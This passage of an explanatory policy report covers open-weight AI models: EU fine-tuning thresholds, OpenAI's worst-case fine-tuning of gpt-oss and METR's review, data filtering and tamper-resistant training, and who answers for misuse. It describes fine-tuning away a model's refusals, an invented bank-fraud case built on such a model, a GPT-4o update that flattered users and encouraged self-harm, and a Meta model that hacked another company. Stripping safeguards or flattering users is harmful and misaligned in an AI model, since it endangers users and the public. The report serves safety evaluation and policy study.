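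Orrick suggests that developers address the gap through contracts. A developer could require customers to report their modifications, allow audits and reimburse any fines they cause. This might work for a lab with a few large customers, but it works badly for open-weight models, because the developer doesn't know who has downloaded them and could lose the open-source exemption by adding conditions. The Commission allows proportionate restrictions on uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, but a duty to report every modification goes well beyond that.

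### Testing the change instead of counting the computing

Schnurr proposes other ways to identify a substantial modification to a high-risk system, some of which would also suit models. Regulators could ask whether a change adds functions that create new risks, or whether it significantly affects accuracy, bias or robustness. They could separately assess changes to safeguards, such as replaced filters or altered safety thresholds. EU guidance on medical devices already gives software makers examples of significant and non-significant changes, and Schnurr suggests similar lists for AI.

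Regulators could compare a model's refusals before and after fine-tuning, which costs far less than fully assessing its capabilities. Deciding what should follow from a bad result is harder. If it triggered a provider's duties, someone who removed safeguards on purpose and posted the model anonymously wouldn't notify the Commission, while an honest clinic that weakened them by accident would have to meet those duties. A lighter duty might make more sense, such as requiring anyone who supplies a modified version of a systemic-risk model to others to run the refusal test and publish the result.

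Schnurr worries that too broad a definition would discourage companies from improving their systems. The concern is reasonable, since a company that fixes a bias in its software shouldn't have to pay for a complete new assessment each time. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the CERRE members that supported or commented on the series that includes his paper, though they aren't responsible for its content.

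The Commission says it will keep looking for other criteria that small companies can use easily, and that it may amend or withdraw its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) as technology and the market change. The one-third rule still appears to stand. The official page for the guidelines lists only the July 2025 version, and Schnurr still relied on it in June 2026. The Commission was then also preparing guidelines on substantial modification and on responsibilities along the supply chain.

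### Five firms and no new provider

The one-third test applies to each fine-tuner separately, but people often modify models that others have already modified. In a hypothetical example, a developer trains a model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, and five firms then retrain it one after another. Each firm uses 30% as much computing as all the earlier training combined.

| Firm (invented figures) | Computing behind the version it receives (10^24 FLOP) | Computing it adds | Computing behind the version it passes on |
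|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 1.5 | 6.5 |
| 2 | 6.5 | 2.0 | 8.5 |
| 3 | 8.5 | 2.5 | 11.0 |
| 4 | 11.0 | 3.3 | 14.3 |
| 5 | 14.3 | 4.3 | 18.6 |

If "the original model" means the version each firm received, no firm adds as much as a third of the computing already used to train it. But together the five firms add 2.7 times as much computing as the developer used. The third firm also takes the total past 10^25 FLOP, the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk. The Commission might say that this firm significantly changed the model's systemic risk and is therefore a provider, even though it doesn't meet the one-third test.

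If "the original model" means the developer's version, the second firm is over the threshold, because 2.0 is 40% of 5.0. The Commission doesn't explain which meaning applies in a chain, or whether several changes by the same firm add up. Orrick thinks they might, and advises firms to keep a running total.

Merging models raises a similar problem. A small firm can combine the weights of two models with very little computing. The Commission counts the training compute of both models when it works out whether the result has passed 10^25 FLOP, so merging two models of 6 × 10^24 FLOP produces one of 1.2 × 10^25. It is unclear whether the second model's training also counts as computing used to modify the first. If it does, the firm could become the provider of a systemic-risk model in an afternoon. Otherwise, hardly any merger will reach the one-third threshold at which a modifier becomes the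 provider.

Adding up the computing would solve only part of the problem, because most fine-tuning uses so little. About 55,000 jobs like the one with 100 million tokens would be needed to reach the fallback threshold for systemic-risk models. A much shorter chain can do harm. One firm might train a model on medical notes, a second might accidentally weaken its refusals, a third might give it access to a pharmacy's ordering system, and a fourth might sell the result as an app. The fourth firm is the provider of a system, and has high-risk duties if the app's purpose is on the Act's list. If the developer's model carries systemic risk, the developer should have considered that someone might weaken the refusals. The second firm has no duties as a model provider, even though it weakened them.

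Schnurr suggests that the AI Office could consider periodic checks on whether many small updates to a high-risk system have together become a substantial modification, although he notes the extra burden. This could work when one company makes all the updates and keeps a record of them. In a chain of unrelated firms, each would have to pass a record of its changes to the next, but the rules for general-purpose models don't require a firm below the one-third threshold to keep such a record.

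## How do developers test for what others will do with published weights?

Very few fine-tuners count as model providers under the EU AI Act, so often nobody has a legal duty to test a retrained open-weight model before people use it. The developer can anticipate some of the danger through *worst-case fine-tuning*. Before publishing the weights, it retrains the model to try to make it as dangerous as an attacker could, then measures what the retrained model can do.

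### What a refusal hides

Developers of open-weight models have usually estimated a model's potential for harm by sending it dangerous requests and reporting how often it refused. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, object that this tests only the released version, which a determined attacker will change.

OpenAI has a set of long questions about creating biological threats, on which human experts score about 20%. The released version of its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored 0% because it refused to answer, so the score didn't show what the model knew. After OpenAI trained the model to comply and gave it more practice in biology, it outscored the experts.

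In worst-case fine-tuning, the developer counts what a stranger might do to the model as part of the model's own risk. Unlike the invented lab's failure rates, the result estimates the most that one capable attacker could get out of the model, without estimating how many people will try. If even that maximum is harmless, the developer doesn't need to know who downloads the file, but if it is dangerous, the developer still has to work out how many people have the skill and motive to reach it.

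### OpenAI attacks its own model

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b in August 2025, under a licence that lets anyone use and modify them. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) examines whether an attacker could fine-tune the larger model to the High level of the Preparedness Framework, in biology and chemistry or in hacking. It also examines whether releasing that model would significantly advance what open-weight models can do in biology.

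To answer them, Wallace and colleagues simulated an attacker with technical skill, good training software, specialised data and a computing budget of at least $1 million. This attacker could do a lot of extra training but could not afford to build a comparable model from scratch. The researchers left out AI self-improvement, the framework's third category, because gpt-oss was not close to the High level in that category and they doubted that a little more training would bring it there.

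They trained one version to stop refusing requests, which cut its refusal rate to nearly zero with no loss of general ability on benchmarks. They trained a biology version to search the web and find mistakes in laboratory procedures. They trained a hacking version on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the player must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text.

The researchers mainly compared gpt-oss with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already judged to be below High. For biology, they also compared it with three open-weight models from Chinese companies: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

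| Test | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long questions on biological threats | About 20% | Lower | About equal to all three |
| Unwritten laboratory know-how | 80% | One point higher | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Errors in published procedures | 54% | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% | Lower | Clearly higher |
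| Professional hacking challenges | Not measured | Lower | Not compared |
| Five simulated networks | Not measured | Both 0% without hints | Not compared |

The fine-tuned model beat the experts only on the long questions. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, the senior staff who recommend safeguards, concluded that the model did not reach High in either area.

For hacking, the evidence for that conclusion was fairly strong. The special training improved the score on professional challenges by less than the margin of error, partly because the original model never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. The model failed mostly because of problems that had little to do with hacking, such as mismanaging its time, misusing its tools and giving up on promising approaches too early.

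Repeated attempts could make up for some of that. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would solve 75% of the professional challenges if it had 367 attempts at each. They thought a well-funded group could make that many attempts when searching published code for flaws, but someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably could not.

The margin was narrower in biology. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran four more tests with OpenAI, and the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 on average. The model card is more reassuring, reporting that SecureBio found the fine-tuned model less reliable than o3 across a wider set of tasks. But o3 was itself near the High threshold, and OpenAI had treated another product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology a month earlier, so the fine-tuned model was perhaps not far below High.

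### An answer that changed during the study

OpenAI's answer to its second question depended on what other companies released that summer. At first it compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, and the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored about 3 to 5 points higher on SecureBio's tests. After Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out, OpenAI added them to the comparison and found them competitive. It therefore concluded that gpt-oss would not significantly advance the field, though it might have concluded otherwise a few weeks earlier.

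The comparison was also uneven, because the researchers fine-tuned only their own model. That probably exaggerated any lead gpt-oss had, which makes the finding of a small marginal risk more convincing. The finding is less reassuring about absolute risk, because an attacker could also fine-tune Kimi K2, and the study did not measure how dangerous the result would be.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability to what was already available. They also warned developers to watch absolute risk, because a series of small increases could take open-weight models to High or Critical levels. For hacking, they compared gpt-oss only with o3, so the study doesn't show whether it was ahead of other open-weight models.

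### What METR could and couldn't check

OpenAI asked outsiders, including the independent AI evaluator METR, to criticise its method before the release. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its published account. METR says these terms did not change its conclusions, but at OpenAI's request it removed a reference to differences between an early draft of the paper and the final version.

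METR read that draft, a description of the training data, and transcripts from a trial run in which OpenAI had fine-tuned a closed model, o4-mini. OpenAI considered only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days. That limit is understandable shortly before a release, but it excluded any flaw that would take two months of new experiments to address.

Several of METR's 17 recommendations concerned the test on errors in published procedures. This test seemed especially important to whether a model would count as High, because o3 had already beaten the experts on the other three biology tests OpenAI then used. An earlier version had overestimated performance. OpenAI corrected it, ran all the models again, and added training data that resembled the test more closely.

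METR classed six recommendations as urgent and judged that OpenAI had carried out five. In total, METR's table shows eight of the 17 as implemented, while OpenAI counted nine. (Across all the outside reviewers, OpenAI counted 22 recommendations and acted on 11. One that it mostly declined was to rerun every test with software that gives the model several tries and picks the best.)

OpenAI only partly addressed one urgent recommendation, which was to publish clear criteria for High. It first replied that it makes a holistic judgement. When METR raised the point again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it shared neither the thresholds nor the reasons for them. METR could therefore assess how hard OpenAI had tried to make the model dangerous, but not how dangerous the model had to become for OpenAI to call it High. That threshold was probably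 the most important number in the exercise, because the model was so close to o3.

METR did not assess the model's overall capabilities or whether OpenAI should publish the weights. OpenAI also did not ask METR to consider fine-tuners with more resources than the imagined attacker. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily and then publishes the new weights. The start-up might have no bad intentions, but a criminal could start from its weights. The review therefore did not cover a chain of fine-tuners like the five firms in the last section.

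### Who has published a comparable test since?

Few developers had followed OpenAI by the autumn of 2025. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) read the documentation of ten widely downloaded model families released that year, each from a different organisation. Only OpenAI reported testing what happens when someone tampers with the weights. The other nine included Chinese models, such as Alibaba's Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and Z.AI's GLM-4.5, and American ones, such as Google's Gemma 3 and Microsoft's Phi-4. Casper and colleagues caution that developers may run tests they don't report.

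The American company Thinking Machines came closer in 2026 with its Inkling models. According to its *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, the company trained versions that complied with harmful requests, then tested their knowledge of hacking and of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It found that they gave no help beyond what existing open-weight models gave. Four outside organisations also tested the models before release.

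This resembles the easier half of OpenAI's study, because Thinking Machines describes removing refusals but not training the model to get better at dangerous tasks. It also summarises the results without scores, so readers can't see how close the models came to other models. The company says its approach will have to change as its models near the frontier.

Meta returned to open weights in August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that can run on a good home computer. In the model card, reproduced in Unsloth's *Muse Glimmer 30B*, Meta rated the model's risk "moderate or lower" in all three areas of its framework. Meta tested the model in biology and chemistry. It inferred the ratings for hacking and loss of control because the larger Muse Spark 1.0 had received the same rating and Muse Glimmer is generally weaker.

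The inference is reasonable for the model as released, but fine-tuning can make a small model unusually good at one thing, and the card doesn't mention adversarial fine-tuning. The card reports that Muse Glimmer scored below a larger open-weight model, Kimi K3, on all six biology and chemistry tests. On one of them, though, the scores were 80.2% and 81.9%, a gap that a little training might close. Meta could reasonably reply that an attacker could fine-tune Kimi K3 instead.

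In its earlier preparedness report on Code World Model, another open-weight model, Meta said it did no malicious fine-tuning because it assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models.

In October, Meta released a far larger model, with 816 billion parameters (*Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, 2026). According to PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), the model is Muse Spark 1.2 under another name, and it came with software support for further training. That support is useful to both honest fine-tuners and attackers.

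Muse Spark 1.1, which Meta released in July, reached the "high risk" threshold before safeguards. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) explains that the company released it because several layers of safeguards reduced the risk to "moderate or lower". Any safeguards that run on Meta's servers stop being effective once people can download the model.

Meta says the open model received extra safety training and met the thresholds of its risk framework (Chen, 2026, *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*). Under that framework, Meta is supposed to consider attackers who can retrain an open-weight model, so a pass should mean that Meta accounted for them. Test scores from a deliberately retrained version would be much better evidence than the pass, because an attacker would try to undo the extra safety training.

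Chinese labs make most of the leading open-weight models, so what they leave unpublished matters more. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) surveyed twelve developers that had published frontier safety policies by April 2026, none of them Chinese, to see what kinds of attacker they considered. It notes that DeepSeek and MiniMax have largely published no such descriptions. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, has at least published figures for one safeguard built into its latest model.

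### Leaving dangerous material out of training

Developers can build safeguards into the weights by leaving dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. They can also train the finished model in ways meant to make harmful fine-tuning harder.

A model trained to refuse still has the knowledge it withholds, but if developers remove that knowledge from the training data, an attacker has to find it and teach it to the model. Casper and colleagues think this works best when a developer removes material on a whole field of science. The effect does not seem to last when the aim is to change simpler behaviour, such as making a model less toxic or more likely to refuse.

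Their main evidence is *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by O'Brien and colleagues, several of whom also wrote the later survey. The team filtered documents relevant to biological weapons out of the training data, using less than 1% of the computing used to train the model. The filter also removed many harmless documents. Models trained on the remaining documents resisted thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning, where a step is one round of adjustments to the weights.

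OpenAI had less success when it filtered hazardous biology from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the amount it used from several other biology collections. Wallace and colleagues expected the model to do worse at biology than o4-mini, which is about as capable in general but was trained without these cuts to its biology collections. It didn't. Casper and colleagues conclude that the details of the filtering matter a great deal, but developers seldom disclose how much they removed, so it is hard to learn from the difference in results.

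Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The model's predecessor had scored 33%.

The removal doubled the share of the test that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. The new model still scored 48 points higher than its predecessor, compared with 57.5 points without the removal, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the increase. The newer download is still far better at hacking than the older one, and Moonshot deserves credit for publishing the numbers that show this.

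Hacking ability may be harder to remove from a model than knowledge of biology. Much of biology consists of particular findings, such as which conditions an organism needs, and Thinking Machines suggests that a developer could withhold those without harming ordinary use. A model that can write and debug software already has many of the skills needed to hack it. The gpt-oss study fits this explanation, since the model was limited less by ignorance of hacking than by general weaknesses, which developers have strong commercial reasons to fix.

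The 81% is also a score for the model as Moonshot trained it. To learn how much protection leaving out the material provides, a tester would have to fine-tune the model on some of it and repeat the test. If the score returned to 90%, the safeguard would delay a competent attacker only for as long as the retraining took.

A model can still get knowledge that is missing from its weights by reading it. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered model could answer questions about biological threats when they gave it a text that contained the answer. A model with a web browser can look for such texts itself. Casper and colleagues suspect that a model ignorant of a field would search less well than one that knows it, much as a layperson would compared with a specialist, but they know of no test of this in large models.

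### Training a model to resist change

Tamper-resistant training has a weaker record. Researchers who propose such methods often report that a model withstands harmful fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. Casper and colleagues report that when other teams attack the same kinds of defence, the best ones last only several hundred steps. Ordinary safety training has often failed within dozens of steps. The methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge or fluency, which developers competing with other open-weight models will be reluctant to accept.

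The two sets of results probably differ because a team that designs a defence tests it against the attacks it had in mind. Casper and colleagues note that a model can resist one kind of tampering but not another. An independent team also has more reason to keep trying to break the defence.

Casper and colleagues say an attack of a few thousand training steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, which most people who would misuse a model can afford. The attacker also needs suitable training data, which may be harder to get, particularly in biology, but nobody has established how much of a barrier that is.

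None of the ten developers in Casper and colleagues' survey reported using tamper-resistant training. Six mentioned removing unsafe data or something similar, some of them in a sentence or two. Methods may have improved since the survey ended in October 2025, but only an independent attack could show that.

### A test on one date, a model that stays available

The result of worst-case fine-tuning depends heavily on what kind of attacker the developer assumes. Zhang found that many safety policies describe the attacker in vague terms such as "well-resourced". The company Magic has an unusually precise policy, which describes a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on computing. Without such details, a tester can't say whether five attempts at a task or a hundred would be realistic. In its hacking tests, OpenAI counted a challenge as solved if the model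 succeeded within 12 attempts, a limit that would fit a cautious intruder better than one willing to keep trying.

The budget a test assumes for an attacker also buys more training each year, and the weights will still be online. Suppose a fine-tuning project costs $20 million on the day of release, more than the attacker in OpenAI's study can spend. If the price of the same training halves every year, the project costs $5 million two years later, and that attacker can afford it.

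New techniques can have the same effect without extra spending. Wallace and colleagues used fairly simple software around the model, and acknowledged that more elaborate set-ups, which split a task among several copies of a model, had improved results in other studies. They also lacked data on some skills. For instance, their hacking exercises included no previously unknown flaws in real software. Their conclusion does not rest on a single method, however, because they tried several other ways to raise the hacking score and none added more than four percentage points.

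Tools matter at least as much. Most of the biology model's improvement came from ending its refusals and from the web browser, and an attacker can connect a better browser to the same weights later. The model card lists gpt-oss's inability to process images as a limitation that makes it less useful in a laboratory. That was true of the model on its own in August 2025, but somebody could pair it with one that can process images.

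A developer that retests an old model might find that its absolute risk has risen because tools have improved. Its marginal risk will usually have fallen, though, because attackers can use better models instead. Few attackers in December 2026 would choose gpt-oss over Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example.

A developer can withdraw a closed model if a later test finds a problem. Casper and colleagues recount that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 after outsiders found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, whose published weights people were downloading more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. A new test could still be worth running, because hosting companies could learn from the results what to watch for, and defenders could learn which weaknesses to fix first.

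## Who should answer for an open-weight model after its release?

People who disagree about open-weight models mostly agree that a developer can release a closed model's weights later but can't take them back once they're published. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), after release the developer also can no longer monitor or block use, or trace misuse to its source, and its fixes reach only the people who choose to install them. Nor can it ensure that the model's text and images are labeled as AI-generated, because anyone who runs a copy can remove the label.

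A developer keeps much more control over a closed model than over an open-weight one. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Khawam (2026) says in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic couldn't check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government lifted the order nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to add safeguards, according to *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026). If Anthropic had published the weights, it could have switched off the models only on its own servers.

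Some people think the developer must answer for what happens after a release, because the release was its last chance to prevent harm. Others would hold only the people who misuse the model responsible, or would also assign some responsibility to the companies that host copies and supply computing power. Still others would make the release gradual or dependent on what the model can do.

### A fraud run from abroad

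An invented case helps to compare these answers. A lab publishes a capable model in March. In April, a stranger trains away its refusals and uploads the altered version to a model-hosting site. Five criminals download that version in May and rent a server abroad. In June they use it to write two million messages that seem to come from people's banks, and 2,000 people lose an average of $3,000, or $6 million in total.

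| Who could have acted | When | How | Cost to lawful users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Before March | Keep the weights private, or delay them | Nobody outside can run, study or adapt the model |
| Model-hosting site | April and May | Remove the altered version, or check who downloads it | Researchers lose some versions; everyone has to prove who they are |
| Cloud provider | May and June | Identify the customer; close the account after a complaint | Small, unless the provider reads its customers' data |
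| Chip supplier | Years earlier | Refuse to sell to the country where the server stands | Every business there loses access to the chips |
| Banks and phone companies | June | Block messages, delay unusual payments | Some honest payments arrive late |
| Police | After the first complaints | Find and arrest the group | Almost none |

Withholding the weights would have prevented every misuse of the downloaded model, but also every lawful use. Most measures taken after release are narrower and interfere less with lawful use, but criminals can evade more of them.

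### Should the developer have prevented it?

An article in Tech Policy Press opposes banning open-weight models. It argues that ordinary use of both open and closed models carries significant and foreseeable risks, and that developers should therefore have to reduce those risks to acceptable levels whether or not they publish the weights.

Only the developer can decide to publish a model's weights, and it does so deliberately. It also knows in general terms what will happen next, including that somebody may remove the model's refusals, and Thompson's standard requires no more foresight than that. If the developer doesn't answer for the result, the only people left to do so may be someone using a false name and five criminals whom nobody can find.

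Making the developer pay for all the harm, however, will stop some releases that are worth having, because most of the benefit of an open-weight model goes to other people. Suppose publishing a model is worth $20 million to its developer and $200 million to lawful users, and leads to $80 million of harm. People as a whole would be $140 million better off, but a developer that had to pay for all the harm would lose $60 million, so it would keep the weights private. A developer that paid for none of the harm would publish even if it came to $500 million.

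The fraud also shows that a developer can sometimes do little to prevent harm short of withholding the model. Worst-case fine-tuning would have shown that the model could write a convincing letter from a bank, which the lab presumably already knew. The lab couldn't have removed that ability by filtering the training data without also removing the ability to write honest letters. The criminals could probably have used a different model anyway.

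The developer has better options for preventing misuse involving biological weapons, such as filtering the training data, which Tse and colleagues say needn't make a model worse at unrelated tasks. A lab that skips such a precaution has a much weaker excuse than one that released a model good at writing letters. The developer's responsibility ought to depend on what it could have done before release and how much that would have burdened everyone else.

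### Should only the criminals answer for it?

Wang and colleagues pointed out that the law doesn't hold telephone makers liable for crimes people plan by phone, and a model that writes letters is about as general a tool as a telephone. The criminals chose the victims, pretended to be a bank and took the money. Holding only the criminals responsible puts almost no burden on lawful users.

It also protects the benefits of openness, which Tse and colleagues list at length despite their concern about the risks. Outside researchers can check a developer's claims and study the model's inner workings, which an API doesn't fully allow. A clinic can use the model while keeping patients' records on its own computers. Someone can adapt the model to a language that no large company finds profitable to support. Security teams can run it on their own systems instead of depending on a few closed providers,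 and more countries and companies get a say in how AI develops.

Meta is again arguing for open models. It began publishing its Llama models in February 2023 but has mixed open and closed releases over the past year, according to *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026). On 10 August 2026 it released Muse Glimmer with a long essay by its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, who argued that a handful of companies shouldn't control powerful AI. He also wanted Washington to remove the hurdles facing American open models instead of restricting foreign ones.

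Chan and Ortutay (2026) note in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* that Zuckerberg's essay appeared days after one of Meta's models hacked another company. Meta also has commercial motives. Nolan suggests that it wants to regain momentum after its recent models fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and to stand out from rivals that keep their best systems closed. The essay's argument about concentration may still be right, but Meta would have reason to make it even if it were wrong.

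In October, Meta released Muse Spark Open, as it had promised in August. Chen reports that people can download it from Hugging Face or through Amazon, Google and Microsoft's cloud services. But Kitson (2026) reports in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Meta wants to keep Muse Wonder, a newer and more advanced system, proprietary. So even Meta, the leading American advocate of openness, evidently doesn't believe that concentration is a reason to publish everything.

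An article in Just Security argues that restricting American open-weight models would also benefit China. Most governments, universities and start-ups will never have the money to build a frontier model, so they will build on open ones. If America shut down its open-weight development, they would turn to Chinese models, and China's progress might not slow at all.

China's government hasn't settled its position either. Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the country's leader, Xi Jinping, called in a July speech for openness and sharing in AI, and also for "security and controllability". The Chinese state routinely insists on both, even where it recognises that they conflict.

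These are good reasons to allow open models, but they don't show that developers have no responsibility for them. A company can oppose a ban on its product and still have a duty to test it properly before selling it. The comparison with telephones is also weaker than it looks, because a phone company can disconnect a number. A published model is more like a lathe, which the maker can't switch off after the sale.

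It is also unclear who counts as "the misuser" in the fraud. The stranger who removed the refusals in April stole nothing and may never have heard of the five criminals. Tse and colleagues divide potential attackers into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and well-resourced actors with means close to a lab's own. They stress that one capable team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download. Holding only the fraudsters responsible would leave out the person who made it easy for thousands of others to commit the same crime.

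The victims depend on police finding five people in another country. Even if the police find them, the $6 million may be gone.

### What can a licence forbid?

A developer can try to pass responsibility on by attaching a licence to the weights. Meta's licences for its Llama models ban fraud and many other uses, and require companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission. DeepSeek instead released its R1 model under the MIT licence, which lets people do nearly anything as long as they keep the copyright notice.

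The licence's ban on fraud adds little in the example, since fraud is already a crime and breaching a contract won't deter the group. To enforce the ban, the developer would have to learn of the fraud, identify the group, recognise that its model wrote the messages, and sue in whatever country the group lives in. It could then cancel the licence, but the criminals would still have the file. A court might also doubt whether copyright protects weights, because an automatic process produced them.

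Licences also get lost because, as Tse and colleagues note, people who upload altered versions to hosting sites don't reliably preserve the original restrictions. If, for instance, 30% of uploads leave out the terms and each new version builds on the one before, only about 34% of third-generation versions will still carry them. Someone who downloads a version without the terms can say, perhaps truthfully, that they never saw any.

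Licences work better on companies that have something to lose. A bank's lawyers will read the terms before the bank builds on a model, and a hosting site can cite the terms when it removes an altered version. Some developers can't easily make their licences stricter, though, because they can lose the EU's open-source exemption if they restrict use too much.

### What can hosts and cloud providers do?

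Companies that store copies of the model or rent out the machines that run it keep some control after the developer has lost it. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that policymakers should recognise that firms providing access to models are often in the best position to act. Tse and colleagues likewise consider identity checks and monitoring by distribution platforms and downstream deployers the main remaining ways to control access.

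A hosting site could have removed the altered version in April, when it had perhaps a few hundred downloads, but the site would first have had to notice it among a great many harmless variants. Removing it also wouldn't have deleted the copies people had already made. Some versions without refusals have honest uses, such as testing a filter, but lawful users would lose fairly little if the site removed only versions whose uploaders advertised them for crime.

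Checking the identity of everyone who downloads a model would be far more burdensome. An article in Just Security argues that this would destroy "the core of open access" while doing little about misuse inside the country. Suppose 200,000 people want to download a model in one month, 20 of them are criminals, and the check stops half of those. If the paperwork makes 5% of the lawful users give up, about 10,000 people go without the model in order to stop 10 criminals, or 1,000 for each, and those 10 may still get a copy from a friend. That trade-off might be justified for a model that could help with a biological weapon, but almost certainly not for one that writes letters.

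The cloud provider is in a better position. It knows something about its customers because it bills them, although the group may have paid with a stolen card. It generally can't see what a customer's server is writing, and most businesses would object if it tried, but it can act on complaints. If the provider closed the group's account after one week of a four-week campaign, and the criminals needed a week to set up elsewhere, they would lose a quarter of their time and perhaps $1.5 million of the $6 million. However, a group that can choose where to rent will look for a provider that ignores complaints.

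Politicians could try to make companies that host open-weight models liable. An article in Lawfare, a website on law and national security, describes talk of holding companies liable for hosting Chinese models, and quotes the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying that sanctions are "on the table". Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations responded with a letter warning against broad restrictions on open models.

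Liability based on a model's country of origin would be a poor way to prevent the fraud. A host can't tell which of its users will commit a crime, so it would probably drop the Chinese models for everyone, and the group would download an American one. A duty to respond quickly to specific complaints, wherever the model was made, would burden lawful users less.

Banks and phone companies appear in the table even though neither supplies AI. They can see the thousands of similar messages and the payments to new accounts that make up the fraud, and can block both without knowing which model wrote the text. They may well be the most useful intermediaries for stopping this kind of crime.

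### Where can export controls work?

Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but "only at the right chokepoints", because developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights.

American export rules generally don't cover published software and technology, so they don't apply to model weights that anyone can download. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* added a control on the weights of certain advanced models, but only closed ones. The US government has since dropped this rule.

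According to the National Law Review, someone who retrained a published model could come under the control only if the further training used more than 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25% of the operations used to train the most advanced open-weight model, whichever was higher. This threshold is about as lenient toward small changes as the EU's one-third test, and the stranger who removed the refusals in April would have used a tiny fraction of the operations needed to reach it.

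The rule also exempted closed models trained with less computing than the most advanced open-weight model. Each open-weight release that raised this threshold would have exempted more closed models. Labs face the same problem when they measure marginal risk against a baseline that rises with new releases.

Controls on chips apply much earlier, and they are better suited to limiting the training of large models than the use of released ones. Generating text takes roughly two operations per active parameter for each token. Muse Spark Open uses only 42 billion of its parameters at a time, so two million messages of 500 tokens each would take about 8.4 × 10^19 operations. A rented server with eight chips, each performing 10^14 useful operations a second, could generate them in about 29 hours. Training a model with 10^25 operations takes about 119,000 times as much computing.

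A government that restricts chips may therefore slow down a foreign lab's next model, but it can hardly stop a small group from using one the lab has already released. The group may not need a server. Meta advertises that Muse Spark Open runs on a desktop computer, Apple's M5 Ultra Mac Studio, though presumably more slowly than on a server.

Even the effect of chip export controls on labs may be fading. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) lists more efficient algorithms, gaps in enforcement and a growing grey market as reasons chips won't be a permanent chokepoint. It recommends several layers of control because people will get around any single one.

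American policy has also been mixed. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes how the government reopened a way for Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China in January 2026, while interest grew in Congress in restricting foreigners' remote access to advanced chips through the cloud. A rule on remote access might make American cloud providers check their foreign customers more carefully, which is more relevant to the fraud than chip sales are, but it wouldn't bind a provider in another country that already owned its chips. In early December, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* still described American controls as at a crossroads between bargaining with China and strict enforcement, with a middle path more likely than either.

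Governments have the most control over closed models, as the June order to Anthropic showed. The order also harmed lawful users, because Americans lost access to the two models along with everyone else. Even that restriction was hard to sustain, because comparable capabilities were still available elsewhere.

### Would a slower release have helped?

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, look for options between fully open and fully closed models. The Just Security article that criticises identity checks also recommends deciding model by model. On this view, a developer can let approved researchers study the weights, offer the model through an API for a while, or let approved users download it.

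Z.ai, a Chinese lab, released its GLM-5.3 model in stages in 2026. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at Z.ai, write that the lab cited the danger of misuse and first gave the model to vetted security partners for testing in controlled settings. It then widened access and offered an API, and it published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

If the lab in the example had offered only an API from March and published the weights in September, the criminals couldn't have downloaded the model in May. If they had tried to run the fraud through the API, the lab might have spotted two million similar messages and closed the account. It would also have learned how fraudsters use its model, and could have warned the banks before releasing the weights.

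The criminals could have waited until September, or used an older open-weight model in June. The delay helps mainly if somebody uses the time to prepare and no equally good model is already available to download. It also makes lawful users wait. Those with the right connections get vetted and wait less, while a small firm in a poor country may wait longest for a model it needs more than most.

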